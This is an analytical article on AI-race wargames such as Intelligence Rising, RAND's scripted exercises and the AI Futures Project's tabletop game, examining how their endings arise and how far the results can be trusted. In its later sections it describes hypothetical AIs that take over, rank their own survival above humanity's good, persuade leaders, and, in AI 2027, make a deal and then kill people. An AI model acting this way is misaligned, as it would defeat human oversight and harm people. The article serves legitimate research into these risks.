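# How Wargames About the Race for Advanced AI End, and How Far Their Results Can Be Trusted

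## What an AI-race wargame is and how it reaches an ending

An AI-race wargame is an exercise in which people play the governments and companies competing to build advanced AI, and their decisions change what happens next. Researchers, think tanks and officials have run such exercises since 2017. The players negotiate, spy, invest and threaten one another through several imagined years. The ending is the state of the world when the game stops, such as war, a treaty, or control by the AI systems themselves. Some organisers report how their games ended, and others report only what the players said during play. How far either kind of report can be trusted depends a good deal on how the game reached its ending.

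There are many competing definitions of a wargame. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) treats Peter Perla's as the best summary of them. Perla defines a wargame as a simulation of warfare, without real forces, in which the decisions of players on opposing sides shape events and are shaped by them in turn. A race for AI need not involve warfare, so the term applies a little loosely here, but an AI-race wargame keeps this feedback between decisions and events, which a panel discussion about AI and war lacks.

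Most AI wargames are tabletop exercises, which people play by talking for a few hours, led by one or two facilitators. A run is one group playing the game once. Sample size is counted in runs rather than players, because twelve people playing together produce a single story.

### From briefing to debrief

The longest-running series is *Intelligence Rising*, which Shahar Avin conceived at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's description of the game, four to twelve people usually play for about four hours. They play elected officials and their AI advisers, or chief executives of technology firms and their teams. Each round represents two years and a game often covers ten to fourteen, so players get perhaps five to seven chances to act.

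*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described an early version with eight fixed roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of China and the United States, and the chief executives and AI lab heads of Tencent and Alphabet. Players read a sheet on their organisation and another on their character. The facilitator tells them to pursue their role's goals and to be realistic but not timid. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions should be one they consider only 10 per cent likely. This advice keeps surprises in the game, but it also means that a strange move may be partly due to the briefing.

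Each turn then goes through the same phases. The players negotiate, then choose private actions, which they reveal only to the facilitator, and public actions, which everybody sees. The facilitator works out the results, a step game designers call adjudication, and reports them in a "world update" that opens the next turn. Some exercises add an AI player, a person who plays the AI systems and pursues whatever goals those systems turn out to have.

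A debrief follows the last turn. The facilitator reveals what was secret, and the players judge how well they played their roles and can challenge any ruling they thought absurd. Avin and colleagues treat this stage as the main check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, so it is unfortunate when the record includes only the ending.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a different format. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session in which ten to sixteen people respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and together they recommend a course of action to the president. An expert briefs the players, they debate, and a notetaker records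 what they wanted to know and what they wished they had. A second briefing then introduces a new development, which usually makes the crisis worse, and at the end the players review their first answers. Perla's definition fits this format poorly because there is no opposing team, and RAND itself mostly calls these sessions exercises.

### One theft, three endings

The method of adjudication can matter more than anything the players do. The following example is invented, including the odds. The American team is a year ahead of the team playing China, and the biggest American company has trained a system that does most of the work of AI research. In the private phase, the player acting as China's president writes "steal the weights" on a slip of paper. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anybody with a copy and enough chips can run the system.

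Under free adjudication, the facilitator reads the slip and rules from judgment. She has read a lot about lax security at AI companies, so she rules that the theft succeeds. She also has to decide whether the Americans notice, which no slip covers. She thinks they would after some months, so in the next world update she announces that a Chinese model has appeared that looks suspiciously like the American one. Both presidents now know that the American lead is gone. They spend the next negotiation phase drafting a treaty on inspections, and the run ends in a deal. A facilitator with more faith in the company's security would have had the theft fail, and the Americans would have had much less reason to negotiate. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in their own free-form runs depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", her picture of how the world works. One variant, the matrix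 game, shifts some of this judgment to the players. In the version that the Schar Strategic Gaming Project offers, players have to justify their actions by structured argument about credibility and resources.

Suppose the same slip goes to a facilitator with a rulebook and a six-sided die. On a 5 or 6, the theft succeeds in secret. On a 3 or 4, it fails in secret, and on a 1 or 2, it fails and the victim finds out. The facilitator rolls a 2, and the American president, who now has proof of the attempt, orders a strike on the data centre that was ready to receive the weights. The run ends in war.

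Anyone can inspect and dispute such a rule, which is its great advantage over a facilitator's hunch. But how often espionage succeeds in this game depends in large part on the numbers its designer chose. Each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, so a team that tries on each of four turns gets the weights with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 per cent, and the victim is equally likely to catch it at least once. If only a 6 succeeded, the chance of getting the weights in four tries would fall to about 52 per cent. Real games tend to mix methods. In the structured version that Avin and colleagues described, dice settled research and development, with one die for each unit of AI "talent" that a team assigned to a project.

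In a scripted exercise, the players' decisions don't change the ending. The players act as the security council of the country that is behind, and they advise their president to steal the model weights. A notetaker records the advice, but turn two opens with a text that the designers finished weeks earlier, in which AI agents that nobody controls have spread through the world's networks and now run the power grids and the armed forces' communications. The run then ends in AI takeover.

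RAND's scripts work on this principle, though they stop short of takeover. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the cyberattack of the first turn and have begun to take over factories. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on a crisis that starts with a Chinese crash programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. In the second turn, an American company always claims to have reached AGI and wants government support. These developments are written into the scripts, so they are not findings about the world. The fixed script does give every group the same second crisis, which makes their advice comparable. In Robot Insurgency the crisis was only roughly the same for each group,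 because Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

### What an exercise can establish

A game's purpose limits what can be concluded from it as much as its method of adjudication does. Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND, distinguished four purposes of policy games in her 2020 dissertation *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*.

A system exploration game draws out how knowledgeable people think the parts of a problem fit together. It can produce a map of the problem or a hypothesis, such as that a lab's security matters more to the race than its budget, but it cannot show how often an outcome would occur. In an alternative conditions game, similar groups face the same situation with one thing changed. For example, half of them might learn that thieves could easily copy their model weights. If those groups sign more deals, the designer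 may conclude that the knowledge made the difference, provided there were enough groups and nothing else set the two halves apart. An innovation game is for inventing options, which then have to be tested by other means. An evaluation game tests an existing plan against a standard that the designer fixed beforehand. One run can expose a flaw in the plan, but a plan that survives has been shown only to withstand that opposition under that adjudication.

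Nearly all AI-race exercises so far are system exploration, and some include a little innovation. RAND's organisers acknowledge this. Rich Girven, who writes for the programme, describes its aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the after-action reports list the issues that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they lacked and the plans they wished they had ready. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, an earlier War on the Rocks article by Bartels, told sponsors to expect topics for further analysis from broad questions and more specific hypotheses from focused ones. In another article for War on the Rocks, she wrote that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. The same limit applies to the stolen weights. Repeated runs can show what people do once they believe the theft has happened, but not whether a real intelligence service could copy the weights,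 because a facilitator, a die roll or a script determined that each time.

An article in Lawfare sorts the uses of wargames into teaching, exploration and analysis. Teaching is hard to combine with the other two. A teaching game succeeds if the players learn the lesson, so a facilitator may steer towards it, for example by adding a crisis when a run drifts into uneventful prosperity. In a game meant to produce findings, the same intervention spoils the data. The designer of such a game wants a fixed starting point, the same rules for every group, a full record, and an ending that she has not chosen in advance. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a three-way tension between analytical utility, realistic context and engaged play, in which a designer who pushes hard for one usually gets less of the others.

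*Intelligence Rising* is used for both teaching and research. CSER says it is meant to teach policy teams and students by making radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible and by passing on lessons from AI governance research. It is also meant to study how those audiences think. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues later drew insights about AI races from the experience of the game's facilitators. But if a game exists partly to make a danger feel plausible, how often its players met that danger is weaker evidence about real AI races than it first looks.

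### The endings

Organisers describe their endings in their own words, so comparing them takes a common list.

- War: the rival states fight, with or without nuclear weapons.
- Deal: the rival states agree to slow, share or jointly control advanced AI.
- Surrender of the weaker side: one state accepts a rival's demands without a fight, because the rival's lead in AI makes resistance look hopeless.
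- Regime collapse: a government falls or somebody seizes it from within, through unrest, a coup or a takeover with the help of AI.
- AI takeover: AI systems, and not any human group, hold decisive power.
- Safe deployment: the most advanced systems are in wide use and people remain in control of them.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of three outcomes: the United States loses the race, it provokes a conflict that might turn nuclear, or "AI itself wins the race". The last two correspond directly to the war and AI takeover endings. The first is broader than surrender, since a state can lose the race and still refuse to surrender.

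One run can contain several endings. In a hypothetical run, two states sign a deal in 2029, one of them cheats, war breaks out in 2031, and by 2033 nobody controls the AI systems that command both sides' forces. An organiser who records only the final state would count one AI takeover, while one who records each event would count a deal, a war and a takeover. Someone tallying the results could then count the failed deal as a success for diplomacy.

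When a game stops also affects how its ending can be classified. CSER's free-form games typically went on until the arrival of radically transformative AI (RTAI), the game's top level of technology, which is meant to change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. If play stops when RTAI arrives, the players may never learn whether it obeys anyone. Avin and colleagues reproduce the last world update from a three-player game in Cambridge, set in 2035. Several sources have confirmed that AGI exists, and their confidence that it is safe ranges from 25 to 75 per cent. This ending can't be classified as a takeover or a safe deployment because the game stopped before anyone learned whether the AGI was safe.

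### From Cold War games to the present series

Prussian officers used wargames to teach strategy from the late eighteenth century, and during the Cold War analysts at RAND and elsewhere applied the method to diplomacy and nuclear crises. A RAND leaflet on gaming traces the idea of the Washington–Moscow hotline to a 1961 game. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, set out the complaints that nobody could replicate a free-form game and that a game with rigid rules normally excluded any alternative its designer had not included. AI became a subject of these games in July 2017, when Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play of AI futures that, in CSER's words, "did not end well". By early 2020 he and his colleagues had held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, and in 2022 a charity, Technology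 Strategy Roleplay, took over the game's development. The number of games jumped in 2025. Girven counted 52 runs of RAND's exercises in about a year, across nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds.

Other organisations have also run exercises. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in California, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, based its *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day session it hosted in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, in which senior officials acted as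 a cabinet. Not all of these exercises concern a race between states. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, 119 participants faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus.

| Organiser and series | Format | Runs known | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER and Technology Strategy Roleplay, *Intelligence Rising* | Rival states and companies; free-form at first, later with rules and dice | More than 30 events by early 2020; 43 games in the later study | Design paper by Avin and colleagues; facilitators' insights in Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
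| AI Futures Project | Rival states, companies and an AI player; facilitator's judgment | About 25 by April 2025 | The scenario *AI 2027*, which drew on the runs |
| RAND, Day After AGI | One government's security council; two scripted turns | 52 in Girven's count; "hundreds" according to RAND | Reports on single scenarios, including Predd and colleagues (6 runs), Smith and colleagues (4) and Shenk and colleagues (10) |
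| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | One cabinet; two scripted turns | 3 | Summary of insights by RAND |
| CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office | Full-day scenario exercise | 1 | Special report by CIGI, with preliminary findings |

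## Intelligence Rising: 43 games with rules and dice

*Intelligence Rising* was entirely free-form until the middle of 2019, when its designers began to add rules. Late that summer they spent five days at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford turning the role-play into a tabletop game, and by April 2020 they were testing an online version. CSER says the rules made games more consistent and let less expert facilitators run them.

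*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports recurring patterns from 43 games, which ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours. The journal *Futures* published the final version under the same title in 2025.

### How a turn works

The four teams are the United States, China, an American technology company (usually Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (usually Tencent or Baidu). The designers tried many other roles when the game was still free-form, but found that actors who neither did advanced AI research nor directly governed it had few useful moves and tended not to change the outcome.

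Each team has scores for hard power (armed force), soft power (influence over opinion, law and talent), cyber power and budget. It also has a single pool of AI "talent" that represents researchers, data and computing power.

A two-year round takes about half an hour to play. Each team commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves them all at once. A team gets two policy actions per turn, which can be almost anything, such as a tax, a blockade, or a bribe for an engineer in a rival's lab. At least one of the two has to be public, according to Intelligence Rising's introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. With only two actions, an American president who uses one on her re-election and the other on Taiwan cannot act on AI regulation that turn.

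Each team must also assign all of its talent to AI work, openly or in secret, though this can include work on safety. When a result is uncertain, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice and looks for a 5 or a 6.

### From the first language model to the safety roll

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries depend on which. One of its two lanes covers language and the modelling of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in increasingly complex environments. On the sample cards in the slides, a team that discovers a general language model gains a point of talent. A product built on that technology adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power.

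The tree has four levels. At the fourth, basic research leads to two systems that count as RTAI. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's term for a collection of specialised services that could together do what an AGI does. Safety research is in the same tree, so a team that pursues it has to use talent that could have gone into getting ahead.

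The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, both to show players that it might be fast and to keep the political world recognisable. As a result, a game usually comes close to RTAI within about a decade of game time, whether or not the players find that timeline plausible.

New applications bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce with their actions. Neglected concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China lower global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10.

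The American team faces an election every two turns, which represent four years. The facilitator rolls dice for the result but also considers circumstances such as unrest, the economy and foreign interference. If the presidency changes hands, the players have to portray the new president.

Facilitators can choose to use a separate rule for treaties. After the teams sign an agreement on AI, the facilitator privately asks each team whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the signatories put a lot of effort into verification.

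When a team deploys RTAI, a last roll determines whether the system is safe, and safety research done earlier improves the chances. This roll was the most consequential, but it was one of the less standardised parts of the game because facilitators varied somewhat in how they judged the safety of an advanced system.

A team wins if it safely develops RTAI, or if it keeps one of its four scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. Maintaining a treaty does not count as a win. Everybody loses if stability falls to 0 or if anyone develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures. These conditions affect the results. For example, states in the games often stockpile hard, soft or cyber power, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that each of these is a way to win.

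### What three facilitators remembered

Avin (20 games), James Fox (19) and Ross Gruetzemacher (15) led the 43 games, sharing some of them. All three had helped design the game. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had facilitated none of the games and drew out the others' experience in what the study calls a structured elicitation. They agreed on three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views. Each facilitator listed answers alone, using notes on their own games where these existed (17 of the 43 games had notes). They then met, put the answers on virtual sticky notes, and sorted and discussed them. The answers about recurring storylines and strategies formed twelve clusters of patterns.

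The study therefore describes recurring patterns but doesn't report how many of the 43 games ended in war, in a deal or in AI takeover. It gives frequencies only in phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few games", which can't be turned into percentages. Here is how its results compare with the list of endings from the previous section.

| Ending | Nearest pattern in the study | Frequency in the authors' words |
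|---|---|---|
| War | The runner-up attacks to stop the leader reaching RTAI | "quite a few games" |
| War | Somebody uses nuclear weapons | "a few games" |
| War | China seizes Taiwan's chip plants | "around a third of the most recent games" |
| Deal | States agree to slow or jointly develop RTAI | "the few games"; defections "common" |
| Surrender of the weaker side | One side gains a decisive lead before RTAI, and play stops | "not frequent" |
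| Regime collapse | None | None |
| AI takeover | A deployed system fails its safety roll | None |
| Safe deployment | Every deployed system passes its safety roll | None |

The match is only approximate in places. For instance, the rules end the game when one side has a decisive lead, even if the weaker side would not have given in. There is no frequency for the two endings that matter most to people worried about AI itself.

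### Attacks by the runner-up

Armed force often played no major part until the endgame. Then the team in second place, usually a state together with its own technology company, would see that its rival was about to finish RTAI and attack to prevent it. The authors call this pattern "bad losers". Such an attack need not be a war, so some of those "quite a few games" may have involved no shooting. The authors' example is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent that either halts Alphabet's research or puts the attackers in a position to steal it.

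The danger depended partly on who was racing. In most games the states competed through companies, by funding, buying from or partnering with them. In "a large minority" they competed directly, which often required nationalising the companies first. When both governments stood back, American companies tended to pull ahead. They often neglected safety, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China. Such a response seemed more common when the race had narrowed to two American firms that were cutting corners to beat each other.

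Cyber power destabilized the endgame more than military power did. Theft of model weights, or of the secrets behind them, was among the most common events across all the games, and it often surprised its victims in the last turns. The authors found it surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power. A successful theft on the final turn could wipe out a lead built over the whole game. The authors suggest that military build-ups were less destabilizing because an army has to grow in public, while a team can accumulate cyber power through private actions. Players also seemed to consider hacking a smaller breach of international norms than an invasion.

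Taiwan came up often because it makes most of the advanced chips. When China invaded, it took over the factories of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, and Western AI companies lost significant ground because they could buy chips only from plants elsewhere. If China restarted production, it also gained computing power. But the authors say that Taiwan was generally not a "game changer" and that disrupted chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it. These findings can both be true if losing Taiwan changed who was ahead but not the direction of the race. The study does not define "the most recent games", so the number of invasions can't be determined.

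War never improved an endgame. It destroyed data centres and safety research, killed or scattered researchers, and gave both sides a reason to deploy in a hurry. Some of this follows from the rules, since a team that loses talent and safety research has worse odds when it rolls the dice. The runner-up's decision to attack is better evidence, because no rule forced it and the players knew they would also lose if an unsafe system appeared or stability hit zero.

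### Deals that came late

The study's abstract lists the emergence of international agreements among the recurring themes, but the detail is less hopeful. Players founded joint organisations and signed treaties about AI. Agreements to slow RTAI or build it together were rare, though, and when the facilitator ran the secret check, at least one team usually cheated. The cheater tended to have a lot of research capacity, so the treaty failed to restrain the team whose compliance mattered most.

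Timing was one problem for negotiations. When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, in the authors' view, races often led to negotiations in the endgame, but these usually failed to satisfy both states. When teams hastily drafted an agreement, someone often broke it, and the game ended in cyber attacks or fighting. The game's time limits may exaggerate this problem. Negotiators had perhaps ten minutes of a half-hour round to work out inspections. Real negotiators would have months, although a crisis over a nearly finished system might not leave them that long.

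Starting early worked better. According to the study, the chances were best when players recognised the size of the problem at the outset, built trust over several simulated years and ended with a treaty that had rigorous verification. Avin and colleagues had likewise noticed in earlier games that agreements came more easily if cooperation began early and grew, or if a serious accident gave everyone a common threat. Their observation is not independent support, though, because all three of the study's facilitators had helped write up the earlier games.

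The other problem was deception, with most actors in most games behaving well in public but badly in private. In the study's example, a Microsoft team signs a treaty against advancing the frontier before all the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. Players on the two Chinese teams often sat together for most of the game and acted almost as one team, although nobody had told them to.

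According to the paper, China generally had more success at coordinating its own side, largely because it could nationalise its companies. But an American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra dice rolls, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. That may well be realistic, but it means the difference between the two countries was partly built into the rules.

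American elections often broke what agreements there were. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president was "usually very disruptive" to trust and tended to end badly for the world, while players acting as China's government were steadier and took safety at least as seriously as the American team. The authors noticed that their players, mostly from Europe and the United States, were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even the American players were not good at switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. So this pattern reflects how these players imagine both governments. The election schedule depends less on anyone's acting, and it meant that a treaty signed by one president had to survive an election within two turns.

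### Stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3

Global stability nearly always declined. In the study's example, it fell from 7 at the start to 2 or 3 by turn 4, after eight simulated years, mainly because of unaddressed concerns or hostile acts between the two states. At that pace the score would reach 0, and everybody would lose, two or three turns later. According to the slides, games lasted four to six rounds, so a typical game ended close to general collapse. The study does not report how many games reached it.

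They attribute much of the decline to governments. Government players found it hard to invent effective regulation, and they dealt with the harms of the last technology while companies were already building the next. In some games, they were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or closing in on RTAI. In some, a government took strong action on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals.

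The game's design made some decline close to certain. The designers built it so that companies would race ahead and generate concerns unless governments acted first. Government teams had two actions a turn for everything, including elections and Taiwan, while the companies' talent kept producing new applications automatically. The players contributed by failing, in most games, to get ahead of the decline, even after they had seen the same cycle repeat several times.

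The global stability score describes the state of the world, so a low score does not mean that regimes collapsed. The study reports no pattern of coups or revolutions. Players often resisted the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to decide the future on its own. The study raises the question of whether this was sound judgment about markets or a failure of imagination, and mentions the East India Company as a precedent for such a company.

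### Everybody deploys

Two or more teams often reached RTAI on the final turn, which the paper describes as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". A public breakthrough could put several companies within reach at once, or a theft could give the runner-up what the leader had. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and if any system proved unsafe, the game ended badly for everyone.

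By then most companies had put safety off. They spent a good deal of time persuading both their own government and their rival's that safety was important, and tried to get those governments to pay for it. They put most of their own talent into reaching RTAI, and hurriedly attempted the missing safety research just before deployment.

In almost every game, the facilitator then asked the deploying team whether it wanted to delay. No team in the 43 games chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns. This is the study's firmest result, and its only numerical one about deployment. It is more striking because many of the players already knew the arguments about AI risk, and in almost every game at least one actor had advocated for safety, either from conviction or as an easy way to gain soft power.

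### One endgame, roll by roll

The game's incentives explain much of that result. In an invented endgame, global stability stands at 3 on the final turn. Two turns ago, the United States and China signed a treaty against work on fourth-level systems, and both companies supported it. Almost no one spent an action on inspections, because the players were trying to win an election and deal with a blockade.

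During the negotiations everybody reaffirms the treaty. Then the teams write down their moves. Alphabet secretly puts five units of talent on AGI, and Tencent works on safety. China uses its private action for a cyber operation against Alphabet, and the American team uses one of its own to help defend the company's network.

The facilitator begins with the defection check. Alphabet replies that it is cheating, and nobody finds out because so little verification is in place. The team then succeeds on its roll. Its chance of success is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent, if it rolls one die for each unit of talent and needs a single 5 or 6.

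China next attempts the theft. It has a cyber power of 6, and Alphabet and the United States have pooled 3 points each. The slides give no rule for comparing an attack with a defence, so this example assumes that each side rolls one die per point, the side with more successes wins, and a tie goes to the defender. China then has about a 38 per cent chance of winning, and here it wins. The study describes such thefts succeeding even when labs and states had pooled their defences.

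Both blocs now have AGI. The facilitator judges that Alphabet's system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. She gives the Chinese copy 50 per cent, because the thieves got the system but only some of its safety research. Before anyone rolls the dice, she asks both teams whether they would rather wait.

If both deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent. If China waits and Alphabet deploys alone, the chance of a safe ending doubles to 70 per cent. Waiting is clearly better for the world, but a Chinese team that waits on the last turn can no longer win by technology, while one that deploys has a 35 per cent chance of sharing the victory. Alphabet faces the same choice with slightly different numbers. If both waited, no unsafe system would appear, but each would have to trust a rival that had just cheated or stolen, and neither could benefit later because no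 turns remain. So both deploy, and dice rolls determine whether the game ends in safe deployment or AI takeover.

This limits what the unanimous result shows about real companies. A real company would still exist the next day, with customers, regulators and a system it could keep testing. The players had a company's reasons to hurry but few of its reasons to wait. The result still shows that well-informed people, asked directly, will accept a serious risk of catastrophe when a rival is about to take the same risk.

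### Pausing early

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that a decision to pause AI development before AGI or CAIS frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented catastrophe. This is compatible with the finding that no team ever delayed deployment, because a pause halts research before anyone has a finished system. The delay that every team declined would have come after the system existed, when the only remaining decision was whether to switch it on. Players could pause for two turns, resume, and then deploy on the last turn without hesitation.

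The rules favour pausing early. Each turn of waiting before RTAI allows more safety research, which improves the odds on the final roll, and if all the teams pause together, none of them falls behind. A team that waits on the last turn loses its chance to win and gains no further research. Pausing early therefore helped partly because of how the game calculates safety. In reality, the extra time would help only if safety research made real progress during it.

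The study does not report how many games included a pause. It calls such caution "perhaps less realistic", and since agreements to slow RTAI appeared in only a few games, joint pauses cannot have been common. By the final turn, players had stopped listening to arguments for a pause. If this pattern holds outside the game, the time to negotiate a pause is well before anyone can deploy RTAI.

### Treaties that guarantee autonomy

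The games left the authors more worried about war between states. They argue that if one state is about to deploy RTAI that could give it lasting dominance, and nothing would protect the others afterwards, those others may see deployment as a threat to their existence and feel justified in attacking, even recklessly. The authors saw this fear make games end badly even when the leader had done careful safety work, because the runner-up was afraid of living under its rival's values and did not care how safe the system was.

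They therefore conclude that treaties should guarantee the autonomy of every state, democratic or not, after RTAI, whoever builds it first. They consider this guarantee critical if a single system comes to dominate. Although they live in Britain and the United States and are committed to Western values, running the game made them more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race, particularly if a treaty protected Western states. They thought losing the race but keeping their own institutions would be far better than a global catastrophe.

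One objection is that China, once it had RTAI, could break a commitment to let Western states build their own. The authors don't claim to know how to prevent this. They think the parties would have to build technical safeguards into the systems and let one another verify them. That would require what they call unprecedented cooperation on the most sensitive national security technology either side had. States such as Russia, which want to change existing borders, might refuse to sign, and Taiwan and Korea raise similar difficulties.

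It is also unclear how much autonomy would be enough. A Chinese system might comply with Chinese censorship, and a Western state that had to rely on it would be only partly independent.

The games support the first half of this argument better than the second. Facilitators repeatedly watched runners-up attack, and they could ask the players why during the debrief. The study doesn't give the number of games in which teams signed a guarantee of autonomy, or how many of those guarantees held. The scoring may also have discouraged these guarantees, because a team that comes second with its institutions intact has still lost the game. A player who wants to win therefore has less reason to accept the bargain than a real government would.

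The authors' advice to governments reflects the same fear of acting too late. They recommend binding agreements with technical verification, and they want states to decide in advance whether and how they would nationalise AI companies. They suggest that the United States prepare legal options, with safeguards, while there is time to debate them. In their games, American governments usually attempted nationalisation only near the end.

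### The policy tree and later games

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which brought research on how to govern the most advanced AI into the game. The study leaves out every game that used it. This keeps the 43 games comparable, but it means the study doesn't compare groups that had a policy tree with groups that didn't. Such a comparison would be an alternative conditions game in Bartels's sense, and it could test whether government players did badly because they couldn't think of good policies. If that was the reason, groups with a policy tree should do better.

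The team also promised a separate study of the participants, based on surveys and interviews. CSER describes questionnaires before and after play and says publications will appear "shortly"; according to the journal article, results will follow "in due course". The study would measure how the game changes players' beliefs, which matters for using the game in teaching, but it would not necessarily add information about how the games ended.

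Play has continued since July 2024. That year the designers handed their rights in the game to the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay, whose trustees described it as their flagship project in their *Trustees' Report* (2024). The charity's income rose from about £232,000 in the year to April 2024 to about £307,000 the following year, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. By 2025 the company teams could include OpenAI or DeepSeek. Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that he wanted to bring the game to members of the Trump administration.

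In June 2026 the charity presented another game, Science 2030, with speakers from Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. SXSW London's programme entry, *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), describes a role-play about the next five years of AI in science, where friction comes from differing timelines, incentives and priorities rather than from a race between states.

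## Free-form exercises by the AI Futures Project and others

The designers of *Intelligence Rising* added rules to make their games depend less on the facilitator. The AI Futures Project, directed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, still leaves most rulings in its tabletop exercise to the facilitator's judgment, much as Avin and colleagues did in their early games.

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 runs of the exercise when writing the scenario *AI 2027*. It has since led other groups through games that start from that scenario, so the total number of runs must be higher by now.

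### The last months before superintelligence

The project briefly described its exercise in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for a software developer. Facilitators take players through a scenario like *AI 2027*, in roles such as the American president, China and the head of a leading AI company. In the planned online version, language models would play the other characters, and the project hopes that millions of people will eventually try it. One reader interested in the job asked for a write-up of the mechanics because the summary contained so little about them.

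In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game he played with about a dozen people. One person played the American president, another his chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Unlike in *Intelligence Rising*, players didn't have to discover anything to advance the technology. A game can take more than six hours, according to a participant who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's essay about a similar exercise.

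The game also starts late. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in one that began about nine months before superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defined on Lawfare's podcast as AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper. At a few months per round, that leaves time for perhaps three or four rounds of diplomacy. *Intelligence Rising* gives its players about a decade, and players built the treaties that worked best there over several simulated years. A game that starts so late can hardly test that approach.

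Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice for its values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but, if forced to choose, would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity. Kwa describes the same step as drawing the AI's goals from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two.

This draw affects how often games end in AI takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the possible draws produce a hostile AI, that a hostile AI takes over in 80 per cent of its games, and that a friendly one never does. Then 40 per cent of games end in takeover. A designer who was more optimistic about alignment might make only a quarter of the draws hostile, and the rate would fall to 20 per cent even if everyone played the same way. We can learn something from the games about the 80 per cent, which depends on how people respond to a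 hostile AI, but the share of hostile AIs is the designers' assumption.

The results also depend on the abilities of the person playing the AI. Adler noted that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than any a real one would make, which makes takeover look harder than it would be. But Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises, where the facilitator decides whether a clever argument works on a president. That could make takeover look too easy, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

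### War, a deal or effective surrender

One of the takeaways the project published alongside *AI 2027* is that the race to superintelligence will end, geopolitically, in war, a deal or effective surrender. The argument is that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage. Other countries will see this coming and push for an agreement or go to war, and if they do neither, they will have effectively surrendered.

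Much of this is true by definition, because a rival that neither fights nor bargains counts as having surrendered. A run of the game could contradict only the premise that one side gains a decisive advantage. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, the runner-up often stole the leader's model and caught up on the last turn, so there was no single leader to surrender to. The AI might also take power from both countries, in which case it hardly matters which of them was ahead.

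*AI 2027* itself goes beyond the three outcomes. It has two endings, which 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In the extinction ending, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a deal between the two countries before killing the people in both. So the claim is about how the rivalry between states gets settled and doesn't tell us who will hold power ten years later.

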